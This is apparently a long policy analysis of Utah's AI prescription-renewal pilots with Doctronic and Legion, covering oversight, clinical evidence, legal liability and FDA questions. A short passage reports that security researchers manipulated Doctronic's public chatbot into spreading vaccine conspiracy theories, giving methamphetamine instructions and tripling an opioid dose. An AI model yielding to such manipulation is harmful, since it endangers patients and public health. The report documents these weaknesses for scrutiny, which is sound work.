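Doctronic's signed contract requires physicians to review renewals in advance for "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and does not mention groups. OAIP's account of the amendment confirms that the count used to be a total, although it refers to 250 prescriptions, not patients.

Other descriptions conflict. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, says physicians review the first 250 renewals "of each drug class". Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes 250 cases overall, which is closer to the contract. Dinsmore's note refers to 23 February 2026 as a future deadline, so the per-class version was circulating within weeks of the launch. Doctronic may have been describing its plans that way before the state amended the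 contract, but OAIP gives no date for the amendment.

This change probably protects patients more than any other the state made. If the groups match the formulary's nine classes, physicians must now check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can leave phase 1. The old rule required checks only on the first 250 patients' requests, so Doctronic could have met the count mostly with blood pressure pills and then sent out blood thinners without a prior check.

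### Outside checks and new pilots

When the pilot began, Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment, as Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, noted in a commentary summarized in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's slides later listed third-party validation of Doctronic's data as one of the improvements and named Mello as a member of its advisory group.

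By October, the checking depended on the ten volunteers. That is workable for one small pilot, since each volunteer would have about 120 cases if two clinicians read each of 600 renewals. Relying on volunteers would be much harder to sustain across several pilots, and they have less time than paid auditors to investigate what later happened to patients.

The medical board's working group on AI now meets regularly with OAIP, which gives the board an earlier say but no veto.

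Utah expanded the program before it had Doctronic's results. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three pilots added in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Mello had warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use of AI in health care can quickly lead to far more than anyone first envisioned.

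### What carries over to Legion

Utah will probably oversee Legion much as it oversaw the first pilot, because the same two agencies supervise both companies with similar powers. OAIP is likely to negotiate with Legion over the data the company must send and to add conditions during the pilot. The office is unlikely to suspend the service while clinicians still check every renewal. It will probably publish short status notes, and the most useful numbers may come from records requests.

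The specific improvements may not apply to Legion. When Utah signed with Legion in mid-March, it had at most two monthly reports from Doctronic. The May memo, the count for each medication group and the board's working group all came later, or at least became public later. OAIP lists no amendments to Legion's agreement. Legion's terms are already stricter than Doctronic's in one respect, because they set numerical thresholds for concordance.

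Legion's first test, as publicly described, still pools requests for all its drugs. Pooling matters less here than it did for Doctronic because most of Legion's drugs are antidepressants. But if nearly all of the first 250 requests were for sertraline and escitalopram, clinicians would learn little about how the system handles bupropion, which can cause seizures in some patients.

Doctronic's experience also suggests that Legion's schedule is optimistic. Doctronic received about 60 requests a week for a list of nearly 200 drugs. At that pace, Legion would get roughly 640 requests between a 31 December launch and mid-March, enough to finish phase 1 but not phase 2. If the state counted only renewals that the AI completed, Doctronic's pace would give Legion fewer than 170, too few to finish even phase 1. Legion could attract patients faster, since antidepressants are common and it has new funding,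 but it would need about twice Doctronic's weekly requests to reach monthly sampling in time.

Doctronic's safety results are weak evidence about Legion's software because the two companies use different systems. Doctronic's public figures also do not separate antidepressants from allergy pills or cholesterol drugs, and even its mental health category combines antidepressants with drugs for migraine, dementia and Parkinson's disease. A breakdown by drug would be more useful, because 11 of Legion's drugs were on Doctronic's original list. That breakdown would still cover a different group of patients, since Legion's agreement has its own limits on who qualifies.

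The risk ratings are just as hard to transfer to psychiatric refills, because a disagreement that would usually be minor for an allergy pill may not be minor for someone with suicidal thoughts.

OAIP's argument about medical records applies more strongly to Legion than to Doctronic. In its May memo, the office said that a record might reveal a new bipolar diagnosis that a patient taking an SSRI might not mention. It also said that a single conversation with an AI system does not reliably capture mood stability. Marcus, the invented patient with signs of mania, could have such a diagnosis in his psychiatrist's notes. OAIP recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but no public document shows that it has asked the same of Legion.

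## What do psychiatrists and other clinicians object to, and what does the evidence say?

Psychiatrists who have commented on Legion's service mainly object that a chatbot may miss what patients leave out, that easy renewals may keep people on drugs they could stop, and that the service may do little for people who cannot get care. The third objection has the most support, because the service helps only people who already have a prescription, and many of them have free or cheaper ways to renew it. The first two are harder to judge because Legion had not launched by 2 December, according to Constantin, so the evidence comes from other AI systems and from ordinary care.

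### Can a chatbot notice what a patient leaves out?

Hart interviewed two psychiatrists about the plan. Brent Kious of the University of Utah worried that the system may not ask the right questions and that patients may answer incorrectly. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, questioned whether any AI system today can understand the context behind one person's medication plan.

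The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has conceded part of this objection. In its May memo on Doctronic, it wrote that a clinician who meets a patient can observe the patient's demeanor, which a text exchange with an AI system does not directly reproduce. It also noted that a doctor may have stopped or changed a drug at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in pharmacy data.

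Legion could have the same problem. If Dana, the invented patient on sertraline, requested a refill at her usual dose days after her psychiatrist told her to start reducing it, her label would still be genuine and her answers might raise no concern.

Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that "risks exist in any remote care model", with or without AI, and that Legion relies on several safeguards rather than a single answer. Kious partly agrees. He said that much of psychiatry depends on what patients report, and that patients can mislead human clinicians too. He thinks a tool like Legion's "could be safe in principle, but it all depends on the details."

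One of those details is whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous case in five. If the misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same case about once in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if all three relied on the same false answer, a case that got past the first would usually get past the others, and the combined miss rate would stay close to one in five.

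Several of Legion's safeguards have this weakness because they depend on what the patient reports. The limits on drugs make a mistake less harmful but no easier to notice.

The pharmacist, who can also escalate a renewal, is a more independent check because pharmacy records may show another drug the patient didn't mention. But the pharmacist can do little about a hidden symptom and may not see drugs the patient buys elsewhere.

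Kious thinks most psychiatrists would renew an established patient's prescription without an appointment, so they wouldn't see the patient's face during the renewal either. They would have the chart and their memory of the patient, and Legion may have neither. But Legion's system must ask about suicidal thoughts, side effects and pregnancy, which a busy psychiatrist answering a pharmacy's request might not do.

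A psychiatrist who has known a patient for ten years is probably a better check on a refill request than Legion's set of questions. If the request would otherwise go to a covering doctor who has never met the patient, Legion's questions could well be the better check.

### How well do chatbots handle medical and suicide-related questions?

Much of the research tests chatbots on more open-ended work than renewals. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study led by Rachel Draelos that appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in February. The researchers put 222 patient-style questions to four chatbots, and 16 physicians rated the 888 answers. Claude did best, with 21.6% of its answers rated problematic and 5% unsafe. Llama had the highest share of problematic answers, at 43.2%, and the physicians rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe.

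These error rates are weak evidence about Legion's system, though they would be alarming in a renewal service. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics. The chatbots had to write advice from scratch, whereas Legion's system has to either approve a fixed dose or leave the decision to a person. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

A more relevant study is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), in which McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide by level of risk. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk questions, and none of the three directly answered the very-high-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels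 of risk.

That middle range matters for Legion because a patient may hint at hopelessness without mentioning death. But the study tested how general chatbots answer questions, while Legion's system has to ask them. A fixed list of screening questions with strict escalation rules could do better, especially if the rules require involving a clinician after any unclear answer.

Even honest answers to a good questionnaire have limits. In *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?* (2013), Simon and colleagues followed more than 84,000 outpatients who had filled in the PHQ-9. About 4% of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who reported none.

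The question helps identify people at higher risk. But far more people report no such thoughts, so many of the later attempts can come from that group. If 950 of 1,000 patients reported none and 50 reported them nearly every day, those rates would mean about four attempts in the first group and two in the second. Legion's system should escalate all 50 patients in the second group, but it could renew prescriptions for the other 950. A psychiatrist who relied on the same question would have the same difficulty.

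Torous also helped write a review of the harms of mental health chatbots, which SmarterArticles summarizes. The team started with 3,137 papers, kept 119 and identified 22 types of harm. They concluded that nobody knows how often problems such as invented facts and excessive agreement with users occur, or how much these problems affect people. This supports Torous's caution but does not show that such harm is common.

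Doctronic's published research does not test renewals either. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the company's own scientists wrote the only paper on its technology. They found that the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time in records from 500 telehealth consultations. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before Doctronic started.

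Legion could collect that kind of data before launch without putting patients at risk. Actors could play patients who hide suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, and researchers could compare how often the AI system and human clinicians detected what the actors were hiding. This test would address Kious's objection much more directly than a high concordance rate among stable patients.

Torous also worried about deliberate manipulation. Hart reported that within weeks of Doctronic's launch, security researchers got its system to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, give instructions for cooking methamphetamine and triple a patient's opioid dose. Axios noted that the researchers had used the company's public chatbot and that Utah's version has some separate safeguards.

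Legion's formulary contains no opioids, so the last trick should fail there. Patients could still try again with milder answers, as Kious warned. Legion could make this harder by saving the first answers and showing a clinician what changed.

### Could easy renewals keep people on drugs they no longer need?

Kious told Hart that automated renewals could contribute to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, with some patients taking drugs longer than they need to. Torous said that some people do well on psychiatric drugs long term, while others may benefit from reducing or stopping them. Telling these patients apart takes active management, which is harder if a chatbot handles the check-ins.

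Doctors call the planned reduction or stopping of a drug "deprescribing." *De-prescribing psychiatric medicines*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, calls it "a delicate balance" in its title. ANTLER, a British trial, shows why the balance is delicate.

*Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis et al., 2021) reports a trial that recruited 478 patients who felt well enough to consider stopping their antidepressant. All had either taken antidepressants for at least two years or experienced at least two episodes of depression. They took citalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline or mirtazapine, all of which are on Legion's formulary.

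Half the patients in the trial kept taking their drug, and the other half gradually switched to placebo pills. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group. Within a year, 39% of those who continued had relapsed, compared with 56% of those who stopped. That is about 17 extra relapses for every 100 people who stopped, while 44 of every 100 who stopped got through the year without one.

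These results support renewal as the default for someone like Dana, who has taken sertraline for two years and feels well. If she ran out because she couldn't reach a prescriber, she would be stopping without a plan and probably without tapering. But the results also support Kious and Torous, because a large minority of the patients who stopped did fine for at least a year. Some people in Dana's position would want to try stopping if a doctor explained the odds.

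The trial also shows that patients who are stable on an antidepressant can still relapse. If the relapses among patients who kept taking their drug were spread evenly over the year, about 4% of those who had not yet relapsed would have done so each month. Legion's patients may differ from British patients who were considering stopping, but Legion should expect its system to encounter worsening patients fairly often.

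A doctor's review can lead many people to stop taking antidepressants. In Kendrick and colleagues' *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants* (2024), family doctors in Britain reviewed long-term users who were well, and some practices also offered support online and by phone. More than 40% of patients stopped within six months, with or without the extra support. These patients all wanted to stop, so the share would probably be lower among Legion's patients.

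Legion's main protection against over-treatment is the agreement's requirement that patients periodically see a health care provider. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, gave Perrone a reason for such visits: when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Smith was speaking for himself and about Doctronic.

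Under the rule, a visit every six months could mean more review for some patients, such as those whose psychiatrists have been renewing their prescriptions by message for two years. But the published terms do not require the clinician to discuss whether the patient still needs the drug, so the visit could be a quick formality. It also need not be with the person who first prescribed the drug.

Legion's business model also gives it little reason to encourage discussion of reducing or stopping the drug. The AI system cannot lower a dose, so a patient who wants to taper off has to see a clinician. A patient who stops the drug no longer needs the subscription. Utah could reduce this problem by requiring clinicians to have that discussion at each visit, and by asking Legion to report how many patients then reduced or stopped the drug.

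### Who would find it easier to get their drugs?

The state's case for the pilot starts from a shortage of care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says up to 500,000 residents, or about one in seven, lack adequate access to behavioral health care. The office doesn't explain how it reached its estimate.

Others have described the number differently. Hart reported that shortages had left 500,000 residents "without access", which sounds more severe than lacking adequate access. MacWaters spoke of hundreds of thousands of people living in shortage areas, but some of them have a clinician.

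Even if the state's figure of 500,000 is right, Legion could directly help only a small part of this group, because people who have never seen a psychiatrist or another prescriber have no prescription to renew. If one in ten of them took a drug on Legion's list, roughly the share of American adults who take antidepressants, that would be 50,000 people. The true number is probably lower, since people who lack care are less likely to have a prescription and Legion excludes anyone who isn't stable.

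Kious doubted that the tool would increase access for those who most need care. He believed most psychiatrists already renew such drugs for free unless something worries them. Hart pointed out that Legion's AI isn't allowed to handle those cases.

That argument is strong for patients who have a responsive psychiatrist. But Kious gave a general impression of the profession without citing figures, and many people get their antidepressants from a family doctor. Some patients have lost their prescriber because they moved, they changed insurance or their doctor retired. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, lists provider shortages and cost among the barriers to getting a renewal.

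These patients could benefit most from Legion. But they would still need a clinician within six months, so the service would mainly give them time to find one.

Patients who run out can also ask a Utah pharmacist for an emergency refill. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, as long as the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has the prescription on file. All of Legion's drugs could qualify, so someone who runs out on a Friday evening may be able to get more pills the same day.

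### How many missed refills could the service prevent?

The best argument for faster renewals is that some people stop their medication by accident. The state's memo cites estimates that link not taking medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs each year in the United States.

These figures cover all kinds of drugs and all reasons for not taking them, including forgetting doses, disliking side effects, being unable to afford the drug and deciding it is no longer needed. A faster renewal helps only if the patient isn't taking the drug because a refill wasn't authorized, and the memo does not estimate how often that is the reason with antidepressants.

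The scholars whose work Winship Cancer Institute summarized took a similar position on Doctronic. They thought AI renewals might help people with chronic diseases keep taking their drugs, but saw risks for patients whose condition can change quickly. Many people with depression are in both groups, because missing medication can harm them, and so can renewing a prescription without noticing a relapse.

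Legion could find out how much it helps by asking patients, with each request, how many days of pills they have left and what they would do without Legion. If most had a week's supply and a psychiatrist who answers messages, the benefit would be mainly convenience. If many had already run out and had nobody to call, the state's case would be much stronger.

The state also argues that automating renewals lets clinicians spend more time on complex cases. This could help people who have no prescription, but the effect would be small at first. If each renewal takes a clinician three minutes, automating 10,000 renewals a year would save 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time clinician's time. Automation would save less time during the first 1,250 requests, because clinicians must review every one.

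### Is $19 a month a good price?

$19 a month is expensive for most people who need only renewals. The table shows the yearly cost for a patient who needs a renewal every three months.

| Service | Price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usual psychiatrist, if Kious is right | Free | $0 |
| Doctronic | $4 per renewal | $16 |
| Legion (planned) | $19 a month | $228 |
| Sesame | $79 a month | $948 |

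The Doctronic price comes from Dinsmore. In March 2025, the telehealth company Sesame announced a subscription that costs about four times as much as Legion's but includes unlimited messaging and a licensed provider who handles prescription requests and refills (Sesame, 2025).

Doctronic is the most awkward comparison for Legion because Doctronic's original drug list included most of the drugs on Legion's. Legion's psychiatry-specific rules may be worth paying for, but a patient who only wants a routine renewal may already have access to a cheaper AI service.

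Legion could be better value if its fee covered the visit required every six months, but Hart did not report whether it does. If patients pay for that visit separately, the service will be least affordable for people without insurance, who are also among the most likely to lack a regular prescriber.

MacWaters told Constantin that when a drug is working well, a routine refill should be "nearly instantaneous". Some people will pay $228 a year for that. But the state has justified the pilot by the shortage of care, and selling faster refills to people who already have treatment would do little to relieve that shortage.

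### Do the medical associations object to Legion itself?

Kious and Torous were talking about Legion, but most of the statements from medical associations concern Doctronic or AI prescribing in general. Several of the associations' conditions still apply to Legion because they cover any system that renews prescriptions without a physician's approval.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has been critical since Doctronic's launch. In January, its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". The AMA has also warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", according to Perrone.

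At its annual meeting in June, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool instead of an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Delegates want laws to require that autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including AI used for prescriptions, work at the direction of the treating physician, respect continuity of care, and have transparent data on safety and effectiveness that others can audit (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

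Legion's planned service would probably fail the first condition, because the patient's own psychiatrist may not be involved. Legion could at least improve continuity by notifying that psychiatrist of each renewal and giving them a chance to object. This would also have caught the problem in Dana's case, where her psychiatrist had just told her to reduce her dose.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the chair of Utah's medical board about the state's renewal pilot. In the letter, Carney and Tipton urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. Legion's agreement, as publicly described, does not require such validation.

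Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from clinicians' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the authority to prescribe, but this doesn't explain psychiatrists' objections to Legion well because, according to Kious, they often renew these drugs for free. Legion and its investors also have money at stake, so it makes more sense to judge both sides by their evidence.

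Pharmacists have focused more on particular drugs. According to the state's May memo, members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about the higher-risk drugs on Doctronic's formulary. None of those drugs is on Legion's list, so Utah has already avoided some of these problems by keeping the list short.

The American Psychiatric Association (2026) has been more neutral. On a page updated on 26 March, a day before news of the Legion agreement broke, it uses "AI prescribing" for everything from recommendations that physicians review to systems that renew prescriptions on their own. It notes supporters' argument that these tools could improve efficiency and ease physician shortages.

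Members of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) are divided over AI. The APA's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 psychiatrists, and 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. In the APA's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches, 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective, and 23% were unsure how the risks and benefits compare. These answers covered AI-assisted treatment in general, so psychiatrists might be more comfortable with AI renewing a stable patient's sertraline, or less comfortable once they learned that no clinician would check the renewal first.

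## What legal questions arise when software renews a prescription?

The hardest legal question is who prescribes the drug when Legion's AI system can send a renewal to the pharmacy before any clinician has seen it. Utah treats a licensed physician as the prescriber because physicians set the rules the system follows. Federal law, which Utah cannot waive, may require more. Injured patients could still sue, since Utah has promised only that its licensing agency will not take enforcement action. None of this has been tested for Legion, which had not launched by 2 December.

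### Who is the prescriber?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every AI renewal carries the name, license and National Provider Identifier (a federal ID number for health professionals) of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. The physician approves the renewal "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system."

With per-refill sign-off, a doctor reads the answers of Dana, the invented patient on sertraline, and decides that she should keep taking it. With approval by protocol, a doctor agrees in advance that the system may renew sertraline for any patient who meets certain conditions. The software applies those conditions to Dana, and the doctor may never know about her case. Legion must use per-refill sign-off in phase 1 and could rely on a protocol from phase 2.

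Protocols are common in medicine. In many clinics, a nurse or pharmacist renews blood pressure pills under rules that a doctor has signed. A licensed person normally applies those rules and can notice when a patient doesn't fit them. In Legion's later phases, software would do both.

The difference matters for licensing because Utah's ordinary rules already allow a doctor to sign off on each renewal. Legion probably needs little of its waiver in phase 1, but it needs much more in phase 2, when the system's decision is enough to send the prescription.

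What the doctor approved also affects how a court would assign blame. If the doctor personally approved Dana's renewal, a court can ask whether that decision was reasonable for Dana. If the doctor approved only a protocol, the court would have to ask whether the protocol was reasonable and whether the doctor checked that the software followed it.

Utah's contract with Doctronic is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that a practitioner still issues each order. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the company may, "using its artificial intelligence technology, authorize the renewal" of a prescription. The contract also protects the named prescribers from discipline, which they would need much less if they were deciding each case themselves.

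Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician, told Perrone that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that". This is formally wrong, because Utah's agreements don't license anyone, but it fairly describes what the software would do in phases 2 and 3.

A company without such a waiver risks a lawsuit like Pennsylvania's against Character Technologies. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the state sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Pennsylvania argues that the company itself practiced medicine without a license, and it wants a court order to stop this without having to prove that anyone was hurt. Legion's system would not pose as a psychiatrist, but a state without an agreement with Legion could try a similar argument against AI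 renewals.

### Does federal law require a human prescriber?

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, at 21 U.S.C. 353(b), lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug mainly when a "practitioner licensed by law" has prescribed it or when the prescriber has authorized a refill of an existing prescription.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, wrote a New England Journal of Medicine article about Doctronic's pilot with I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh. In a university news release about the article, she said the plain text of the law calls for a licensed human physician. She thinks the Utah program "might be a violation" that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not acted on.

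The loose use of "refill" creates a legal problem. If Dana's renewal counts legally as a refill of her old prescription, the prescriber who must authorize it is arguably her own psychiatrist, who may not know about the renewal. Legion would be better off treating it as a new prescription from its own physician. That physician is certainly a licensed practitioner, but nobody has settled whether a physician can prescribe for Dana by approving a protocol that software then applies.

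Legion could also argue that the AI system is itself the practitioner. Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says it is unclear whether "practitioner" can include something nonhuman, and that Congress or the courts may have to decide. The argument looks weak for now because federal law leaves licensing practitioners to the states, and Utah insists that it has not licensed the software.

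The pharmacy could also be penalized. A drug dispensed without a valid prescription counts as "misbranded", and selling it is a federal crime. A state agency cannot excuse anyone from a federal offense, although Steinbrook suggests that Utah's waiver protects the pharmacy. Prosecutors seem very unlikely to charge a pharmacist over a routine antidepressant prescribed under a real doctor's name. But a cautious pharmacy chain could still refuse AI renewals, which would hurt Legion even without a court ruling.

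### Is the software a medical device?

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. Gerke says a device typically needs the agency's authorization before it reaches the market, even for a pilot. The New England Journal article, as Steinbrook quotes it, concludes that Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

Doctronic's executives, however, told Perrone of the Associated Press (2026) that their AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. No public document shows that Legion has sought it either.

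The same software can count both as practicing medicine and as a medical device. States decide who may practice medicine and the FDA decides which devices doctors can buy, so a surgeon's state license does not exempt a surgical robot from federal review.

Federal law exempts some software that only advises a health professional, if the professional can check the basis for the advice. Legion might try to use this exemption in phase 1, although its system also questions patients directly. From phase 2, no professional would check the advice before the prescription went out, so the exemption would be very hard to claim.

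The FDA has said little in public about Utah's program, and nothing specific to Legion. Early in 2026 it declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the matter was outside its regulatory purview, according to Dinsmore. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The AP interpreted the FDA's plan as a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration.

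Neither statement means that Utah's pilots are legal. The FDA doesn't change the law by choosing not to act, so it could change its mind under new leadership or after a death. Gerke said that "it all comes down to the FDA", which is roughly right for whether the pilots can continue, though patients and other states can also go to court.

One recent FDA decision suggests that this kind of software falls within the agency's remit. Manatt Health reports that in late June a company called UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses within limits their own clinician sets. The FDA spokesperson's statement about chatbots came out days later, so the agency may not regard UpDoc's product as a chatbot, or the statement may have been slightly out of date.

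UpDoc's product can change a dose, which Legion's cannot, but it acts on behalf of a clinician who knows the patient. The FDA reviewed it as a device, so it is hard to see why software that renews antidepressants without such a clinician would need no review. UpDoc's clearance also shows a route to federal approval that Legion could take.

*The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines the FDA's role. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who wrote the paper with Christopher Robertson, told the Associated Press that companies may gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence". He thinks they risk losing public trust and provoking a backlash in the longer term.

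### The bill that would let AI prescribe

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (2025) explains that a state would have to authorize the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize it.

The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Gerke still described it as a proposal in 2026, and Manatt Health's review of federal activity through July does not mention it. If the bill is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

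Even if the bill passed this month, it would probably not help Legion. Utah's agreement might not count as the state authorization the bill requires, because the state says the agreement is neither a license nor an approval. Legion would also need FDA clearance, and there is no public sign that Legion has it.

Some experts doubt that the FDA condition would protect patients much. One expert interviewed in the 2025 article called it "a little bit of a red herring", because the FDA often authorizes AI devices based on past data from one or a few institutions. A system could do well on such data and still do badly with patients in rural Utah.

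The bill weakly supports Gerke's reading of current law. Congress would have less reason to change the definition if AI could already prescribe, but legislators often propose bills simply to remove doubt.

### Who could a harmed patient sue?

Suppose Legion has reached phase 2, and its system misses the signs of mania in Marcus, the invented patient who sleeps three hours a night. It renews his escitalopram under the name of Dr. Reyes, an invented physician who has never seen his file. A pharmacy fills the prescription the same day. Over the next two weeks, Marcus gets much worse, empties his savings and crashes his car.

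His strongest claim would be against Legion, for running its service carelessly. He would argue that a competent clinician would have recognized the signs of mania and held the renewal. The agreement would help him because it requires the system to escalate this kind of case. He might also claim that the software was a defective product, though courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

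Causation would be the difficult part, because Marcus had taken escitalopram for a year and might have become manic even without the renewal. An expert would have to persuade the court that Marcus would probably have avoided some of the harm if a clinician had stepped in. If he had hidden his sleepless nights from the system, Legion would blame him for part of the harm.

Marcus would need Legion's records to prove what the system asked and how he answered. Doctronic promised the state that it would log every decision point and make the logs available for review, but its contract excuses its AI system from a telehealth provider's usual duty to give patients their medical records. If Legion has the same exception, Marcus might have to sue before he could see the records.

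The claim against Dr. Reyes is less certain. Malpractice normally depends on a relationship between doctor and patient, and Dr. Reyes never dealt with Marcus. But the prescription carries the doctor's name and license, and OAIP tells the public that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". A court could well decide that a physician who allows thousands of renewals under their name accepts some duty to those patients. Marcus could also argue that Dr. Reyes approved a protocol with poor questions about mania.

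The pharmacy has the best defense. A pharmacist who received a valid-looking order for Marcus's usual dose had no way to know about his sleep. The case would be different if the pharmacy's own records showed a dangerous interaction with another drug. Labeling a renewal as AI-generated gives the pharmacist a reason to look more carefully, but a plaintiff's lawyer could cite the label if the pharmacist failed to do so.

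If the same thing happened in phase 1, a clinician would have approved the renewal before it went out and would be the obvious person to sue. Legion could then argue that the clinician's decision, not the software, caused the harm. One state bill in Manatt Health's review would stop AI companies from using that argument to escape liability. States had introduced about 20 AI liability bills in 2026, including this one, and none had passed when the review came out.

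### What does Utah's waiver block?

The waiver limits what DOPL can do to Legion and its clinicians, but it doesn't give anyone immunity in court. DOPL can waive its own power to protect the public by restricting or removing a license, but it can't waive an injured patient's right to seek compensation through a malpractice suit.

The table follows the wording of Doctronic's contract, which probably resembles Legion's on these points.

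| Possible action | Who would bring it | Does the waiver block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for letting the AI authorize a renewal | DOPL | Yes, while the company keeps to its agreement |
| Discipline for other misconduct | DOPL | No |
| Malpractice or negligence suit | The patient or family | No |
| Consumer protection case | Another state agency | No |
| Enforcement of drug or device law | Federal authorities | No |

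Doctronic's waiver allows the AI system to send renewals to pharmacists but does not mention discipline of pharmacists who fill them. Utah seems unlikely to punish a pharmacist for taking part in its own program, but a written promise not to do so would be safer for the pharmacist.

The state protected itself more thoroughly by requiring Doctronic to hold OAIP and DOPL harmless from claims that arise from the company's work under the agreement. If Legion accepted the same clause and Marcus sued the state for allowing the pilot, Legion would have to bear the cost.

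### Would there be money to pay a claim?

Before companies enroll any patients, OAIP requires them to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI decisions, or to self-insure. Explicit coverage is useful because an ordinary malpractice policy might not cover a decision that no doctor made.

The requirement is looser than it sounds. OAIP gives no minimum amount of coverage in its public answers, and a company that self-insures pays claims from its own money. If Marcus won $2 million from a self-insured Legion, he could collect the full amount only if the young company had it to spare. Legion has raised more than $23 million in total, but investors provided that money for growth, and Legion has surely spent some of it.

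Legion's insurance matters more when fault is shared, because under Utah law each defendant generally pays only its own portion. If a jury put Marcus's losses at $1 million and assigned 80% of the fault to Legion and 20% to Dr. Reyes, the doctor would owe $200,000. If Legion went bankrupt without insurance, Marcus could lose most of the other $800,000.

Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Marcus might not sue until a year after Legion's pilot ends, so the company would need coverage that continues after the pilot. OAIP does not say whether it requires such coverage.

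The main body of Doctronic's contract has no insurance clause. But *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, refers to contractual malpractice coverage for Doctronic's AI decisions, so Doctronic may have arranged coverage separately. OAIP could answer most of these questions by publishing Legion's coverage limit and whether Legion self-insures.

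A physician deciding whether to become Legion's prescriber of record should ask the same questions. Sheppard Mullin advises health care providers to review their own exposure, because the law on malpractice involving AI is unsettled.

### What did the JAMA Health Forum analysis conclude?

Stanford professor Michelle Mello raised several of these problems in March 2026, within days of when Legion signed its agreement. Her analysis in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, concerned Doctronic's agreement. It credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including a ban on using patients' data for other purposes.

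Mello's main legal criticism was about accountability. Utah's contract kept patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, so patients who accepted the terms might have given up part of that right. TechTarget reports that Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for prescribing errors that injure patients.

OAIP's ban on "broadly" disclaiming liability leaves room for narrower terms, such as a cap on damages or a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. People should check Legion's terms for both before they sign up.

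The analysis also criticized the lack of plans to make Doctronic's own evaluation public. It added that even error-free renewals can leave doctors with fewer chances to check on other health problems, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. The regular visits that Legion's agreement requires should reduce this loss.

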